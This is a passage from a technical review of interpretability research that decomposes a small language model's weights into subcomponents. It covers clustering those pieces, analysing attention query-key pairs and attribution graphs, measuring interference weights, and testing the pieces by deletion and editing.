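The experiment on the original model is important because a decomposition trained on two sentences can produce the right outputs through computation that GPT-2 doesn't use. Most of GPT-2 is not needed for these sentences, so training can write new computation into the unused pieces, for example a few in the last layer that output the right sport. Christensen and Smith often saw signs of this. To discourage it, they replaced only a random selection of layers at each step, so that invented pieces could not depend on one another. Since the suppression also worked in GPT-2 itself,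 training is unlikely to have invented the "Woods" piece.

The label "golf" is still too broad for this subcomponent. After the edit, the model could complete "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods", so it had not lost the concept of golf or the association from golf to Woods. The printed excerpt from the 100 facts includes a tennis player, a sprinter and a footballer but no other golfer, so it is hard to tell whether the subcomponent links only Tiger Woods to golf or golfers in general to their sport.

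## Grouping subcomponents into larger components

Some pieces of the decomposed language model, such as the three value pieces for punctuation, have such similar labels that the pieces could be parts of one mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues wrote a clustering procedure to find such cases. It joins pieces that tend to be necessary at the same token positions, regardless of what they read and write.

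### The cost of a grouping

The procedure first turns importance values into yes-or-no answers. The model needs a piece at a position if the piece's importance there is above 0.01, and it needs a group wherever it needs at least one member. With k groups, the cost of a grouping is

L = Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

where sᵢ is the number of positions that need group i and rᵢ is the group's rank, which the procedure takes to be its number of pieces.

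The formula comes from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best description of some data is the shortest one. Here, the description tells someone which parts of the network are active at each position. If they already have a numbered list of all k groups, you can identify each active group by its number, which takes log₂ k bits. Otherwise you have to send the matrices themselves, and the length of that message grows with the number of rank-one pieces. The setting α determines how much weight the formula gives to this second length. Larger groups mean fewer numbers to send, but they also add pieces to the description that do nothing at that position.

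Braun and colleagues had derived an objective of the same form for APD, and they describe α as controlling the resolution of the decomposition. At α = 0, the grouping that needs the fewest bits is a single group containing the whole network, since choosing from a list of one takes no bits. A very large α leaves almost every piece on its own. Group size therefore depends on the analyst's choice of α as well as on the network.

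### When two pieces merge

Consider two pieces that start out as separate groups. A position that needs both costs 2 log₂ k + 2α, and a position that needs only one costs log₂ k + α. After a merge, either kind of position costs log₂ k + 2α. Merging therefore saves log₂ k bits wherever the model needs both pieces and adds α wherever it needs only one. Ignoring the tiny change in k, the merge lowers the cost if

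α × (positions needing exactly one) < log₂ k × (positions needing both)

Suppose the model needs each piece at s positions, and let c be the chance that it needs one piece given that it needs the other. Then cs positions need both pieces and 2(1 − c)s need exactly one, which gives

α < [c / (1 − c)] × (log₂ k) / 2

This is the condition Bushnaq and colleagues state. It assumes that the merged group's count is s₁ + s₂ minus the number of joint uses. Their formula for the cost of a merge uses the same symbol for the merged count and the joint count, but their condition follows only if the symbol in that formula means the merged count.

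The language model has 9,972 pieces in use, so log₂ k starts at about 13.3:

| Chance c that the model needs one piece given the other | The pieces merge if α is below |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 0.9 | 60 |
| 0.99 | 658 |

For example, suppose the model needs each of two pieces at 1,000 positions, 500 of which they share. At α = 5, the separate pieces take about 36,600 bits and the merged group about 34,900, so they merge. At α = 10, the separate pieces take about 46,600 bits and the merged group about 49,900, so they stay separate.

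The rule works less well for pieces used on almost every token. The query and key pieces that direct attention to recent tokens are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Both are therefore important on at least 965 of every 1,000 tokens, and just one of them on at most 35, so the rule merges them at any α below about 366. These two pieces do work together, but the calculation would give the same result for two unrelated pieces that were equally common.

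Merging two unrelated rare pieces can reduce the total number of bits, which is another problem that the simplified condition hides. Going from 9,972 groups to 9,971 shortens every group number by about 0.000145 bits. The model needs about 205 pieces per position, so over a million positions, merging any two groups saves about 29,700 bits through shorter group numbers. Suppose the model needs each of two pieces at 1,000 of those positions, but never both at the same position. At α = 5, merging them adds only 10,000 bits for the extra rank, so the total falls.

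The paper's full formula includes this saving, which is so large because every group gets a number of the same length, however rarely the model uses it. If common groups had shorter numbers, as in an efficient code, the merge would save only about 2,000 bits and the two pieces would stay separate. On average the model needs a piece at about 2% of positions, but a few pieces that it needs almost everywhere raise that average, so many pieces are probably rare enough for the length of the numbers to matter. A merge that reduces the total number of bits is therefore weak evidence that two rare pieces belong together.

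### Searching for a good grouping

At the start there are about 50 million possible pairs. Bushnaq and colleagues rank them by how much each merge would change the objective being minimized. Always merging the best pair early on could rule out a better grouping later, so they draw a pair at random, with a probability that falls steeply down the ranking. With their settings, the best pair has about an 18% chance of being drawn, and the best five together have about 63%.

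Merging continues until everything is in one group. The procedure then returns the groups that existed when further merges stopped lowering the cost.

Each piece belongs to exactly one group, so grouping can reunite a mechanism that VPD has split, but it can't separate two mechanisms that share a piece. For example, the piece 0.mlp.down:3473 is active both on text about women and in various scientific contexts, so any group containing it would include both roles.

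### Two groups for opening brackets

Bushnaq and colleagues describe two groups that they found while studying how the model closes an angle bracket. One contains the value piece 1.attn.v:102 from the second layer and the value pieces 2.attn.v:121 and 2.attn.v:484 from the third. Its members all seem to matter mainly on left angle brackets, including tokens such as "></" that join the bracket to other symbols. The other has four pieces, including 2.attn.v:234 and 2.attn.v:961. These seem to be active on left angle brackets, left curly braces, opening quotation marks and the beginnings of links.

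Each piece in the first group was interpretable before grouping, and the group's description is much the same as those of its members. The grouping adds the information that the model tends to use these pieces together, across two layers. It also seems to leave out two similar value pieces in the second layer, 1.attn.v:249 and 1.attn.v:788. Both appear to specialise in angle brackets as well, but the paper mentions a group only for 1.attn.v:102.

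Grouping also affects whether the pieces are uniquely determined. 2.attn.v:121 and 2.attn.v:484 come from the same matrix, so if they are always needed together, the split between them is arbitrary. The label "left angle brackets" would still be right for each piece, but we would learn nothing about the network from how the two differ. 1.attn.v:102 comes from a different matrix, so it can't be mixed with them.

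### Why the authors seldom grouped pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used grouping because single subcomponents were usually interpretable without it. This is decent evidence that many single subcomponents are interpretable, but much weaker evidence that groups would be no better, because they never properly tested the grouping procedure.

They say they did not tune α carefully because individual subcomponents already seemed fairly interpretable, and they warn that the groups they report may not be the best available. Since that judgement led them to seldom group subcomponents, how seldom they did so can't also count as evidence for it.

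A more serious limit is that the procedure counts two pieces as used together only when they are used at the same token position. When the model attends from a later token to an earlier one, it uses a query piece at the later position and a key piece at the earlier one. Suppose it uses the query piece at positions 9 and 30 and the key piece at positions 4 and 25. The two pieces work together each time, but their joint count is zero. Bushnaq and colleagues give induction as a case where this could happen. Value and output pieces have the same problem, since value pieces act at the position information comes from and output pieces act at the position it moves to.

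One would most expect to need groups in attention, because a query piece has no effect without a key, but the procedure cannot detect most of these pairings. Consistent with this limitation, every member the authors name in the two bracket groups is a value piece, which the model uses at the bracket itself.

The pieces had also been tested separately during training, which is stricter than testing them as a group. In the earlier mask example, pieces B and C cancel each other, so as a group they could have an importance of 0, but as separate pieces both have to be treated as necessary.

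Grouping them after training does not correct this, because a group counts as needed wherever any of its members is needed. If such pairs are common, some pieces and groups will seem to be in use on texts where they make no difference, which will make those pieces and groups harder to label.

### Testing groups against their members

Bushnaq and colleagues report intruder detection only for single pieces, so their results don't show whether groups score better than the pieces in them. The one comparison they report is of how similar the results of different training runs are, which is 0.318 for components and 0.283 for rank-one pieces. But they do not explain how they matched the components, and they give a chance level only for the pieces, so the small difference is weak evidence that grouping helps.

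Intruder detection could be applied to groups by drawing the texts from all the positions where the model needs any member. If the members do the same job, the group should score about as well as they do. If two members do unrelated jobs equally often and never together, the texts would be a mixture, and the group would score only about 0.30 even if each member would score 1 alone. A single piece with two equally common roles would score the same. But if the model always needs the members together, the texts for the group and for each member are identical, so the test can't distinguish the group from its members.

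A second version of the test would include only positions where the model uses every member of a group. A piece with two roles might look incoherent on its own but have a single role when the model also uses a certain other piece. Suppose the model uses one piece for both women's names and chemistry, and another for names of every kind. The positions where it uses both would mostly be women's names. The clustering rule can't reveal this because it counts a group as in use even when only one member is.

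Joint ablation would compare the damage from removing each member with the damage from removing them all. If single removals do almost nothing and joint removal does a lot, the members can compensate for one another, as with the six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found to promote words beginning with a vowel. If the members form a chain in which every step is essential, removing one does about as much damage as removing all of them. In both cases the group is the better unit for predicting the effect of an edit. If the joint damage is about the sum of the individual damages, the pieces may be separable and the group is mainly a convenience.

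It would also help to test removing members on inputs where the group is supposed to be unneeded, first scaling them all by the same amount and then scaling each independently. If only the independent scaling changes the output, as with B and C, the members belong together in a way that counting how often they are used together does not measure. Random groups of the same size, with members used about as often, would provide a baseline for all these tests.

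Comparing subspaces would show whether different training runs find the same group even when they split it into different subcomponents. Suppose that one run splits the 2×2 identity matrix along the axes and another splits it along axes rotated by 30 degrees. The best-matching pieces have a cosine similarity of 0.75, but both sets of pieces sum to the identity, so the groups have a similarity of 1. For groups in real networks, one would compare the spaces that the members read from and write to, one matrix at a time. This comparison also needs a baseline, because any groups will agree if they are large enough. Two runs that each put a whole matrix into one group would agree almost perfectly without having found any structure.

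### Methods that look for larger units directly

APD forms its larger units during training. It keeps or drops each component as a whole, so the parts of a component need not be removable separately. To discourage needlessly large components, Braun and colleagues penalised the sum of the singular values of each active component's matrices, with each value raised to a power p below 1. With p = 0.5, the penalty is 1 for a matrix with a single singular value of 1, and about 1.41 for a matrix with two singular values of 0.5. Training therefore tends to reduce each matrix's rank, which is its number of nonzero singular values.

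This penalty adds up ranks across layers, so the same computation can incur a larger penalty when a network spreads it over several layers than when it fits into one. This gives APD a slight bias towards components that occupy few layers. Braun and colleagues consider this a defect, because they want to find the parts of the learned algorithm regardless of how the architecture is divided. The clustering penalty for VPD has a similar bias, since it penalizes every piece in every matrix. APD also often needed extensive tuning to find the right components in toy networks, although this was less of a problem in the larger ones.

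Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, took a different approach two months before SPD appeared. Their method, L3D, decomposes gradients instead of weights. For each input, it takes the model's output on another, randomly chosen input as a reference and measures how far apart the two outputs are. The gradient of this distance, g, lists how fast the distance changes as each weight changes. L3D then learns a set of low-rank directions in the space of weights, which the authors call subnetworks, so that a few of them nearly reproduce the gradient for any input:

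g ≈ V_out Λ V_in g

Here V_in turns the gradient into one score per subnetwork, Λ keeps only the largest scores (10% of them in these experiments), and V_out sums the corresponding subnetworks, weighted by their scores. A subnetwork can span several matrices, and the analyst sets its rank in advance. The subnetworks do not have to sum to the original weights. Each one describes a change to the weights that would affect certain outputs, which is not quite the same as a part of the existing weights.

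In the toy model of superposition with five features, L3D found one subnetwork per feature. Each subnetwork grouped the two steps that handle its feature, writing it into the plane and reading it back out. The subnetworks missed 19% of the gradient, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference between features.

Another of their toy networks was meant to contain rank-five circuits. It had 30 inputs in six sets of five, and the inputs in each set were always active together. L3D correctly found a subnetwork for each set, but rank-one subnetworks reproduced the gradients nearly as well as rank-five ones.

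The circuits may have a higher rank even though rank-one subnetworks fit them well. If active inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, as in the usual version of this toy model, the five inputs in a set tend to rise together, and about 80% of their total squared length lies along the direction in which all five are equal. A rank-one subnetwork can follow that direction and do fairly well, but it cannot tell apart two inputs that differ only in how the activity is distributed within the set.

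Chrisman and colleagues also tested separability, using a network with four hidden layers that squares each of five inputs. L3D found one subnetwork per input. Moving the weights along one subnetwork changed the output for that input substantially and the other outputs very little. Larger moves also affected the other outputs, but much less. This is encouraging because L3D relies on gradients, which strictly describe only the effects of very small changes. But the subnetworks left 32% of the gradient unexplained, probably in part because the 10% setting allowed less than one subnetwork per input on average.

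The evidence from language models is thin. The researchers split one attention block of TinyStories-8M, a model trained on children's stories, into 100 subnetworks, with an error of 40%. Many of the examples they show are easy to describe. One subnetwork affects the model's prediction of "you" after "Thank", and another affects its prediction after "Once upon". The researchers say that most of the 100 are interpretable, but they report no scores. They chose the ten subnetworks in the main text from among their favourites and leave labelling the full set to the reader.

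Even among those favourites, larger units aren't always clearer. The examples for one subnetwork mix "shook his", where the model predicts "head", with "looked at each", where it predicts "other". This subnetwork might complete common phrases about gestures, or it might have two functions. Another is active on 41% of inputs, and its examples have little in common except that each sentence could continue with a word such as "and" or "with".

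Fitting the gradients better did not make the subnetworks easier to interpret either. When Chrisman and colleagues applied L3D to a block of an image classifier, it fit the gradients with only 23% error, but 40% of the subnetworks were never active, and many seemed less interpretable than those from the language model. They suspect that some of these respond to particular shapes, which are hard to notice in whole images.

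## How subcomponents act together in attention and circuits

The clustering procedure misses most pairings in attention, because the model uses a query piece at one token and the matching key piece at another. The weights show these pairings directly, since an attention score is a sum with one term for each pair of query and key pieces. Each term depends on both pieces, so a piece can be easy to label and still have no effect without a partner.

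### An attention score as a sum over pairs

Let x be the vector of the current token and y the vector of an earlier one, so that the score is the inner product of the query W_Q x and the key W_K y. Bushnaq and colleagues write both matrices as sums of subcomponents and multiply out:

score = Σ (V_cᵀx)(U_cᵀU_d)(V_dᵀy)

Here c runs over the query pieces and d over the key pieces. The formula omits a constant scaling factor and the similar terms that the leftover matrices Δ add. The first factor is the query piece's reading of the current token, and the last is the key piece's reading of the earlier token. The middle factor is a fixed number that measures how much the two write directions overlap. A pair contributes nothing if any of the three factors is zero. The second layer of the decomposed language model has 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces in use, so each head has 720 pairs.

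Suppose a query piece has a reading of 4 on "is", a key piece has a reading of 3 on "it", and their write directions overlap by 0.5. The pair adds 4 × 0.5 × 3 = 6 to the attention score. If nine other tokens score 0, the softmax gives "it" about 98% of the attention. If the earlier word is "she" instead, the query piece's reading is still 4, but the key piece's reading is only 0.1. The pair then adds 0.2, and "she" gets about 12% of the attention, barely more than an equal share of 10%.

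A query piece and a key piece can direct attention to recent tokens even if their readings are the same on every token, because the model uses rotary position embedding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that grow with their position in the text. Without this rotation, a key piece with a constant reading would add the same amount to every score, which leaves the softmax's output unchanged. With the rotation, the middle factor becomes U_cᵀR_τU_d, where R_τ is a rotation that depends on the distance τ between the two tokens. In a plane that turns by 30 degrees per token, two write directions that start out aligned overlap by 0.87 at a distance of one token, 0.5 at two, 0 at three and −0.5 at four.

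Bushnaq and colleagues measure the interaction between each pair of subcomponents in two ways. The static interaction strength indicates which subcomponents could work together. It comes from the middle factor at each distance, corrected for the arbitrary lengths of the vectors and for the usual sign of each subcomponent's activation. The data-dependent strength is the whole term for two particular tokens, so it indicates whether the subcomponents work together on those tokens.

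### A query piece that needs "it" or "there"

Query piece 308 in the second layer has a high activation on most copula verbs, which link a subject to a description, such as the forms of "to be", "seems" and "remain". The label "copula verbs" fits the piece's activation but not its importance, which is often 0 on these verbs. The piece is usually unimportant in phrases like "the challenge is enormous" and "he was excited", and important in phrases like "it was announced" and "there is a theorem".

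The key pieces explain the difference. Piece 308 has its strongest static interactions with key piece 218, which is active on "it", and key piece 485, which is most active on "there" and also responds to "here" and "it". When none of these words comes earlier in the text, the large reading of 308 multiplies small numbers, so attention hardly changes.

The two pairs are crude detectors. The pair of 308 and 218 often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. It also treats "it is" the same way whether "it" refers to something or is a dummy subject. The pair of 308 and 485 covers some of the same cases but misses others, such as the "it" in "make it probable". When either key piece is important, the same four value pieces are especially likely to be important too, while a fifth tends to be important only with 485. Deleting 218 might change less than expected from its label, because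 485 would still respond to many of the same words.

Subcomponent 308 responds to copula verbs, and it matters when those verbs follow "it" or "there". Only the first fact describes 308 by itself, because the second depends on which key subcomponents the model has. The evidence for this account consists of interaction strengths and predicted importances, so it is weaker than a test that removes the subcomponent.

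### One query piece with two kinds of partner

Bushnaq and colleagues did run such a test on query piece 316. This piece and its partner, key piece 329, are both in use on almost every token. The pair's static strength is highest at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. When they removed query pieces one at a time, only removing 316 greatly reduced the average attention to recent tokens. Subtracting just the term for 316 and 329 from the scores also destroyed this attention.

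But the label "attends to recent tokens" describes the pair, not piece 316 alone. Piece 316 also interacts with key piece 119, which is important on 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair is strongest at longer distances and directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, which probably helps the model close brackets and continue lists. Deleting piece 316 to stop the model attending to the previous word would also disrupt its attention to these boundaries.

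The toy model of induction in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* has a simpler pairing. In its second layer, one query piece and one key piece together make the repeated token attend to the token that the model should copy. The value matrix, which moves the information from that token, needed considerably more pieces. The researchers attribute this higher rank to the need to distinguish 128 possible tokens.

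### Pieces that span several heads

The write direction of a query or key piece has 768 numbers, 128 for each of the six heads. All the heads share the piece's reading, but the overlap between a query piece and a key piece can differ between heads.

Every query and key piece in the second layer spans more than one head. This is weak evidence that a computation is spread over several heads, because a list of random numbers would span them too. Removing piece 316 gives better evidence, since it reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Head 1 (counting from 0) gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so a researcher who studied whole heads would call it the previous-token head and might overlook the others. Piece 308 is more localised, with most of its weight in head 3 and some in head 5.

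Bushnaq and colleagues also compared what the heads move when they attend to recent tokens. The heads seem to read from largely different parts of the residual stream, possibly because one head's value and output matrices can move only 128 dimensions of information, and several heads together can move more. But the differences from random matrices were small, and the researchers call this evidence weak.

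Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) had already expanded attention scores in the same way, but with sparse autoencoder features as the units. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* splits the residual stream of Claude 3.5 Haiku into these features and writes each score as a sum over pairs of them. One prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later stops after "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Two kinds of pair contribute independently to the model's attention to the earlier "Sue". Features for "Mary" at the current token interact with features for "the token after 'Mary'" at "Sue", and features for the names of aunts and uncles interact with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the names of aunts and uncles, are weak. The table of interactions therefore has a rank of at least two, and no single pair explains why the model attends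 to "Sue".

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) allows for features with more than one dimension. It searches for the query and key subspaces in which a feature lies and estimates the rank of each one. A rank-one decomposition would have to split a two-dimensional feature into several pieces.

Kamath and colleagues also point out that a large score is not enough to explain why a head attended to a token. The softmax weighs each token's score against the others, so the explanation may also have to include why the head did not attend to another token.

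### What an attribution graph records

To follow a computation through all four layers, Bushnaq and colleagues draw attribution graphs. Each node is a subcomponent at one token position, and each edge estimates how strongly one node influences another on a particular prompt. The influence of piece b on a later piece c is

attribution = (∂a_c/∂a_b) × a_b × g_b

where a is a piece's activation and g is its importance. The derivative says how fast c's activation changes as b's activation changes. Bushnaq and colleagues count only the direct effect by blocking the routes that pass through other subcomponents. If b has an activation of 4, an importance of 1 and a direct derivative of 0.5, its attribution to c is 2.

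They concede that such a graph is not the computation itself. The model's output can't be calculated from the graph alone, because an edge gives the strength of an influence and not the function that turns one activation into another. The strengths can also be badly wrong. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens with scores of 8 and 0, and one query–key pair supplies the whole 8. The first token gets 99.97% of the attention, and a small change in its score makes almost no difference, so the gradient estimate of the pair's effect (the derivative times the score) is only about 0.003. Removing the pair would cut the token's share to 50%, a drop of about 0.5, which is nearly 200 times the estimate.

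### Six pieces or 150

Even on a short prompt, the model uses hundreds of subcomponents, most of which have nothing to do with the one prediction a researcher wants to explain. To find the relevant ones, Bushnaq and colleagues keep the subcomponents fixed and train a new set of importance values for that prompt and prediction. The training rewards a high probability for the chosen token and penalises the number of subcomponents in use.

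Their main example is the prompt "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers pruned the graph in two ways. In the simpler version, they used the importance values directly as masks, so a piece with an importance of 0 was always absent. This left six pieces, which form two pathways:

- **The word "princess".** A piece of the first layer's MLP up matrix responds to "princess" and passes the information to 0.mlp.down:3473. A value piece and an output piece in the last layer's attention then carry it to the position of "lost", where it promotes "her".
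- **The word "lost".** Two pieces of the third layer's MLP respond to the verb and promote object pronouns.

The account is easy to follow, and part of it holds in the original model, where removing the output piece on the first pathway changes the top prediction from "her" to "his".

In the stricter version, the researchers also trained the importance values under random and adversarial masks, as in VPD, and got a graph with 150 pieces. They repeated the procedure for "The prince lost his crown." and got a graph with 160 pieces, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the princess graph. The table gives the probability of the correct pronoun.

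| Masks | "her", 6 pieces | "her", 150 pieces | "his", 160 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.586 | 0.586 | 0.512 |
| Importance values | 0.895 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Random | 0.969 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Adversarial | below 0.0005 | 0.443 | 0.383 |

On their own, the six pieces predict "her" better than the whole model does, but the prediction collapses when an adversary chooses which of the other pieces stay. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six are enough to promote "her" but do not suppress the pathways that promote other words. Those pathways are absent when the six pieces run alone, so they don't need to be suppressed.

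Suppose "her" and "the" are the only likely next tokens, and the logit of "her" is higher by 2, which gives it a probability of 0.88. One subcomponent outside the graph adds 6 to the logit of "the", and another subtracts 6. Removing both leaves the prediction unchanged, so a graph pruned without an adversary can omit both. If an adversary keeps the first and removes the second, the logit of "the" becomes higher by 4, and the probability of "her" falls to 0.02. The second subcomponent is therefore necessary in the full model, because it cancels the first.

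Whether failing the test matters depends on what the explanation is for, since nobody runs a language model under adversarial masks. The first pathway is a good explanation of how information about the princess reaches the word "lost", and the removal test supports it. But the six pieces don't explain why the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, because by themselves they give 0.895. They also generalise only partly. On "The lady lost her crown.", the same six pieces still predict "her", but with random masks its probability is just 0.275.

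The settings explain some of the difference in size between the two graphs, but they are unlikely to be the main reason. Relative to the reward for predicting "her", the penalty on importance was about 11 times as strong for the six-piece graph. For a prompt about closing a bracket, the penalties differed only by a factor of two, yet the graphs had 14 and 158 pieces. Pruning with random masks doesn't solve the problem either, since a princess graph pruned this way had 14 pieces and also fell below 0.0005 under adversarial masks.

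The 150-piece graph is incomplete, since a search of only four steps lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues think all 150 pieces probably play some part, but they do not try to explain the whole graph. An explanation built from a few readable pieces can therefore be right about each piece and still leave out most of the computation.

The six-piece graph for the prince prompt also has a pathway from the noun, but the pieces on it are active in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. When run on the princess prompt with only these six pieces, the model produced "his". This suggests that "his" is the default and that the pathway for "princess" overrides it, which would also explain why the full model produces "his" when one piece of that pathway is removed.

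Piece 0.mlp.down:3473, which is active in both female and unrelated contexts, is another reason to study pieces together. Because it has rank one, it adds the same direction to the residual stream in all of these contexts, and only the size and sign can vary. If those are the same too, later layers can distinguish text about a woman from the unrelated contexts only by using the output of other pieces.

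### Interactions inside the MLP

The attention score formula gives the exact interaction of every pair of pieces. There is no such formula for the pieces of an MLP's up matrix, because each neuron adds their contributions and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. Suppose piece A adds 2 to a ReLU neuron's input and piece B adds −3. The neuron outputs 2 with A alone, but 0 with B alone or with both, so A has no effect when B is in use. The decomposed model uses GELU, a smooth function that behaves similarly.

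Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that every piece interacts with every other at thousands of neurons, though this is possible in principle. If it happened, descriptions of single pieces wouldn't predict what the MLP does. But interactions between a circuit that recalls which city the Eiffel Tower is in and one that does arithmetic with months, for example, would produce wrong answers, so training should prevent them.

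In an appendix, they check this with a rough measure of how much piece d interferes with piece c:

I(c, d) = [Σ |Uᵢc| |Uᵢd| / Σ Uᵢc²] × [Σ |h_c| |h_d| / Σ h_c²]

Uᵢc is the weight from piece c to neuron i, and h is a piece's activation times its importance. The first bracket sums over neurons and measures whether the two pieces affect the same ones. The second sums over token positions and measures whether the model uses both pieces at the same positions. A piece's interaction with itself is 1.

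The measure isn't symmetric. Suppose piece c affects two neurons equally and piece d affects only the first, all with weights of 1. The model uses c at 100 positions and d at ten of those, always with an activation of 1. Then I(c, d) is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, while I(d, c) is 1. This means c can mostly be understood without d, although d always acts together with c.

In the first layer, most values are far below 1. Many of the large values are between members of the same cluster, and others involve a few pieces that interact with almost everything. This pattern is encouraging for studying small groups, but it partly results from how interaction is measured. The clustering procedure joins pieces that the model uses at the same positions, which is also what the second bracket counts. The first bracket separates pieces poorly unless each concentrates on a few neurons; it would be about 0.64 even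 for two unrelated pieces of equal length with normally distributed weights. The measure also doesn't show whether an interaction changes the model's output.

The second layer's MLP has particularly many interactions, which Bushnaq and colleagues take as a further sign that their decomposition of that layer is "somewhat pathological". The attention pairs described above come from the same layer, though from its attention block, so those analyses would be worth repeating in other layers.

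### Large weights between units that do not work together

An attribution graph covers one prompt. To get a description that holds on every prompt, a researcher might multiply one unit's write direction by a later unit's read direction and treat a large result as a connection. This product is called a virtual weight.

Some unrelated units will have sizeable virtual weights because all units share one residual stream. Two random directions in 768 dimensions usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero, but among 50 million such pairs the largest would be about 0.2. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call a virtual weight an interference weight if it exists only because so many units share the stream and does not help the model. They trained toy networks to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions and compared two that started from different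 random values. The useful weights were significantly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for the same thing in a trained transformer. Their model has one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, keeping track of the transcoder's error, and calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, latents and predictions. This gave 331 million weights. They then defined two quantities:

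- **Effectiveness** is how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, estimated as a KL divergence and averaged over about 537 million tokens.
- **Helpfulness** is how much the loss rises, on average, when someone removes the weight. If the loss falls, the weight is harmful.

The clearest example comes from the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight leading directly from "IN" to a prediction promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. It has little effect, because its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN".

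The formula for effectiveness explains how a large weight can matter so little. For a weight w that promotes one token, it is the average of

½ w² s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability of the promoted token. With s = 1, a weight of 3 towards a token with a probability of one in a million scores 0.0000045. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.08, about 18,000 times as much. Other parts of the model make "utions" so improbable after "IN" that an extra push hardly changes the prediction.

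Some large weights are helpful. For example, one latent for Chinese text has its largest weights to the fragments that make up Chinese characters. But overall, Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful weights at every size. Removing the 70% of weights with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1.

The model was still complex after filtering. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, and about 2.4% of the weights accounted for 90% of the total helpfulness. But 2.4% of 331 million is about 8 million weights, more than the original model has parameters.

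Some useful weights also can't be understood without knowing what other paths contribute. One latent is active mainly on line breaks in computer code, but its direct weight from the line-break token is small, which on its own would suggest little connection between the two. The direct weights from other whitespace tokens are strongly negative. When the surrounding text is code, attention adds a similar positive input for all whitespace tokens, including line breaks, and the negative weights cancel it for all of them except line breaks.

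The units in this study are tokens and latents. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference when researchers multiply the subcomponents of APD or VPD together, but did not test this. If they are right, the static interaction strength between a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent can be large even if the model never uses the two on the same text. The copula pairs are less likely than most to have this problem, because Bushnaq and colleagues also checked their contributions on actual sentences.

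Olah and colleagues raise a deeper problem for methods that split weights into sums. Suppose a network stores two features in one dimension, one as positive numbers and the other as negative numbers, and has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both, and parameter decomposition could reasonably treat it as one piece. But when two features have directions that only partly overlap, their circuits only partly share weights. They suspect that the resulting weight may then be closer to the larger of the two values the circuits need than to the sum of those values. In that case, no set of pieces that adds up to the weight matrix would match the circuits exactly, whether researchers examined the pieces singly or in groups.

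## Removing and editing single subcomponents

If a description of a piece is right, it should predict the effect of changing that piece. Deleting the piece should damage the described behaviour and leave other behaviour alone. In one case, deleting an output piece changed the model's prediction from "her" to "his". Researchers have also replaced a piece's write direction, swapped the write directions of two pieces, and rescaled a piece. Many of these edits worked, but nearly all were on pieces the researchers had chosen because they looked promising.

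### Closing an angle bracket

Given the text "< u , v", the small language model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. The two pieces with the largest direct influence on this prediction are in the MLP down matrices of the third and fourth layers. Bushnaq and colleagues deleted them from the original model, first separately and then together:

| Pieces deleted | Probability of ">" | Odds of ">" |
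|---|---|---|
| None | 0.547 | 1.21 |
| One of the two | 0.158 | 0.19 |
| The other | 0.243 | 0.32 |
| Both | 0.046 | 0.05 |

The lost probability went to other symbols, such as ")" and ")$". The model still predicted a closing symbol, but no longer specifically an angle bracket.

The last column gives the odds of ">", which are its probability divided by the probability of everything else. One deletion divides these odds by 6.4 and the other by 3.8. If the two effects were independent, deleting both pieces would divide the odds by about 24, and the measured factor is 25. So neither piece makes up for the loss of the other on this prompt. This is a little surprising, because the earlier piece also influences the later one through the fourth layer's MLP.

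Deletions elsewhere in the circuit had broader effects. Five output pieces in the second layer's attention bring information to the position of "v". Deleting them cut the probability of ">" to 0.015 and made the end of the text the model's top prediction. Deleting the corresponding pieces in the third layer's attention cut ">" to 0.02 but raised ")" from 0.079 to 0.279 and "]" from 0.015 to 0.075. That layer seems to help the model tell types of bracket apart.

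In the last layer's attention, deleting all but one of the output pieces only lowered the probability of ">" to 0.498. Deleting the remaining piece, 3.attn.o:806, essentially destroyed the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues think this piece has no sophisticated role and just keeps activations at their typical size, which many later pieces depend on. A large effect on bracket closing therefore doesn't show that a piece is specific to brackets. Showing that also requires tests on text without brackets, and the figures in the table come from a single prompt.

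Testing only a stripped-down version of the network can also make important pieces look unimportant. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran only the 158 pieces in their graph for this prompt, deleting the five pieces from the second layer left the probability of ">" at almost 1. When an adversary chose which other pieces to keep, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the result in the original model.

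### Turning emoticons into surprised faces

Bushnaq and colleagues also tried to make the model finish every emoticon with "o", as in ":o". A simple rule that "o" follows a colon would ruin ordinary text, so the edit had to depend on the context. They found six pieces in the third layer's MLP down matrix that are active on the first characters of emoticons and have little or no activation elsewhere, even on the same characters. They picked one of the six, 2.mlp.down:2359, and replaced its write direction U with

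U′ = −α u_o / |u_o|

Here u_o is the direction that raises the model's score for "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The read direction V stays the same, so the new matrix is

W′ = W − (U + α u_o / |u_o|)Vᵀ

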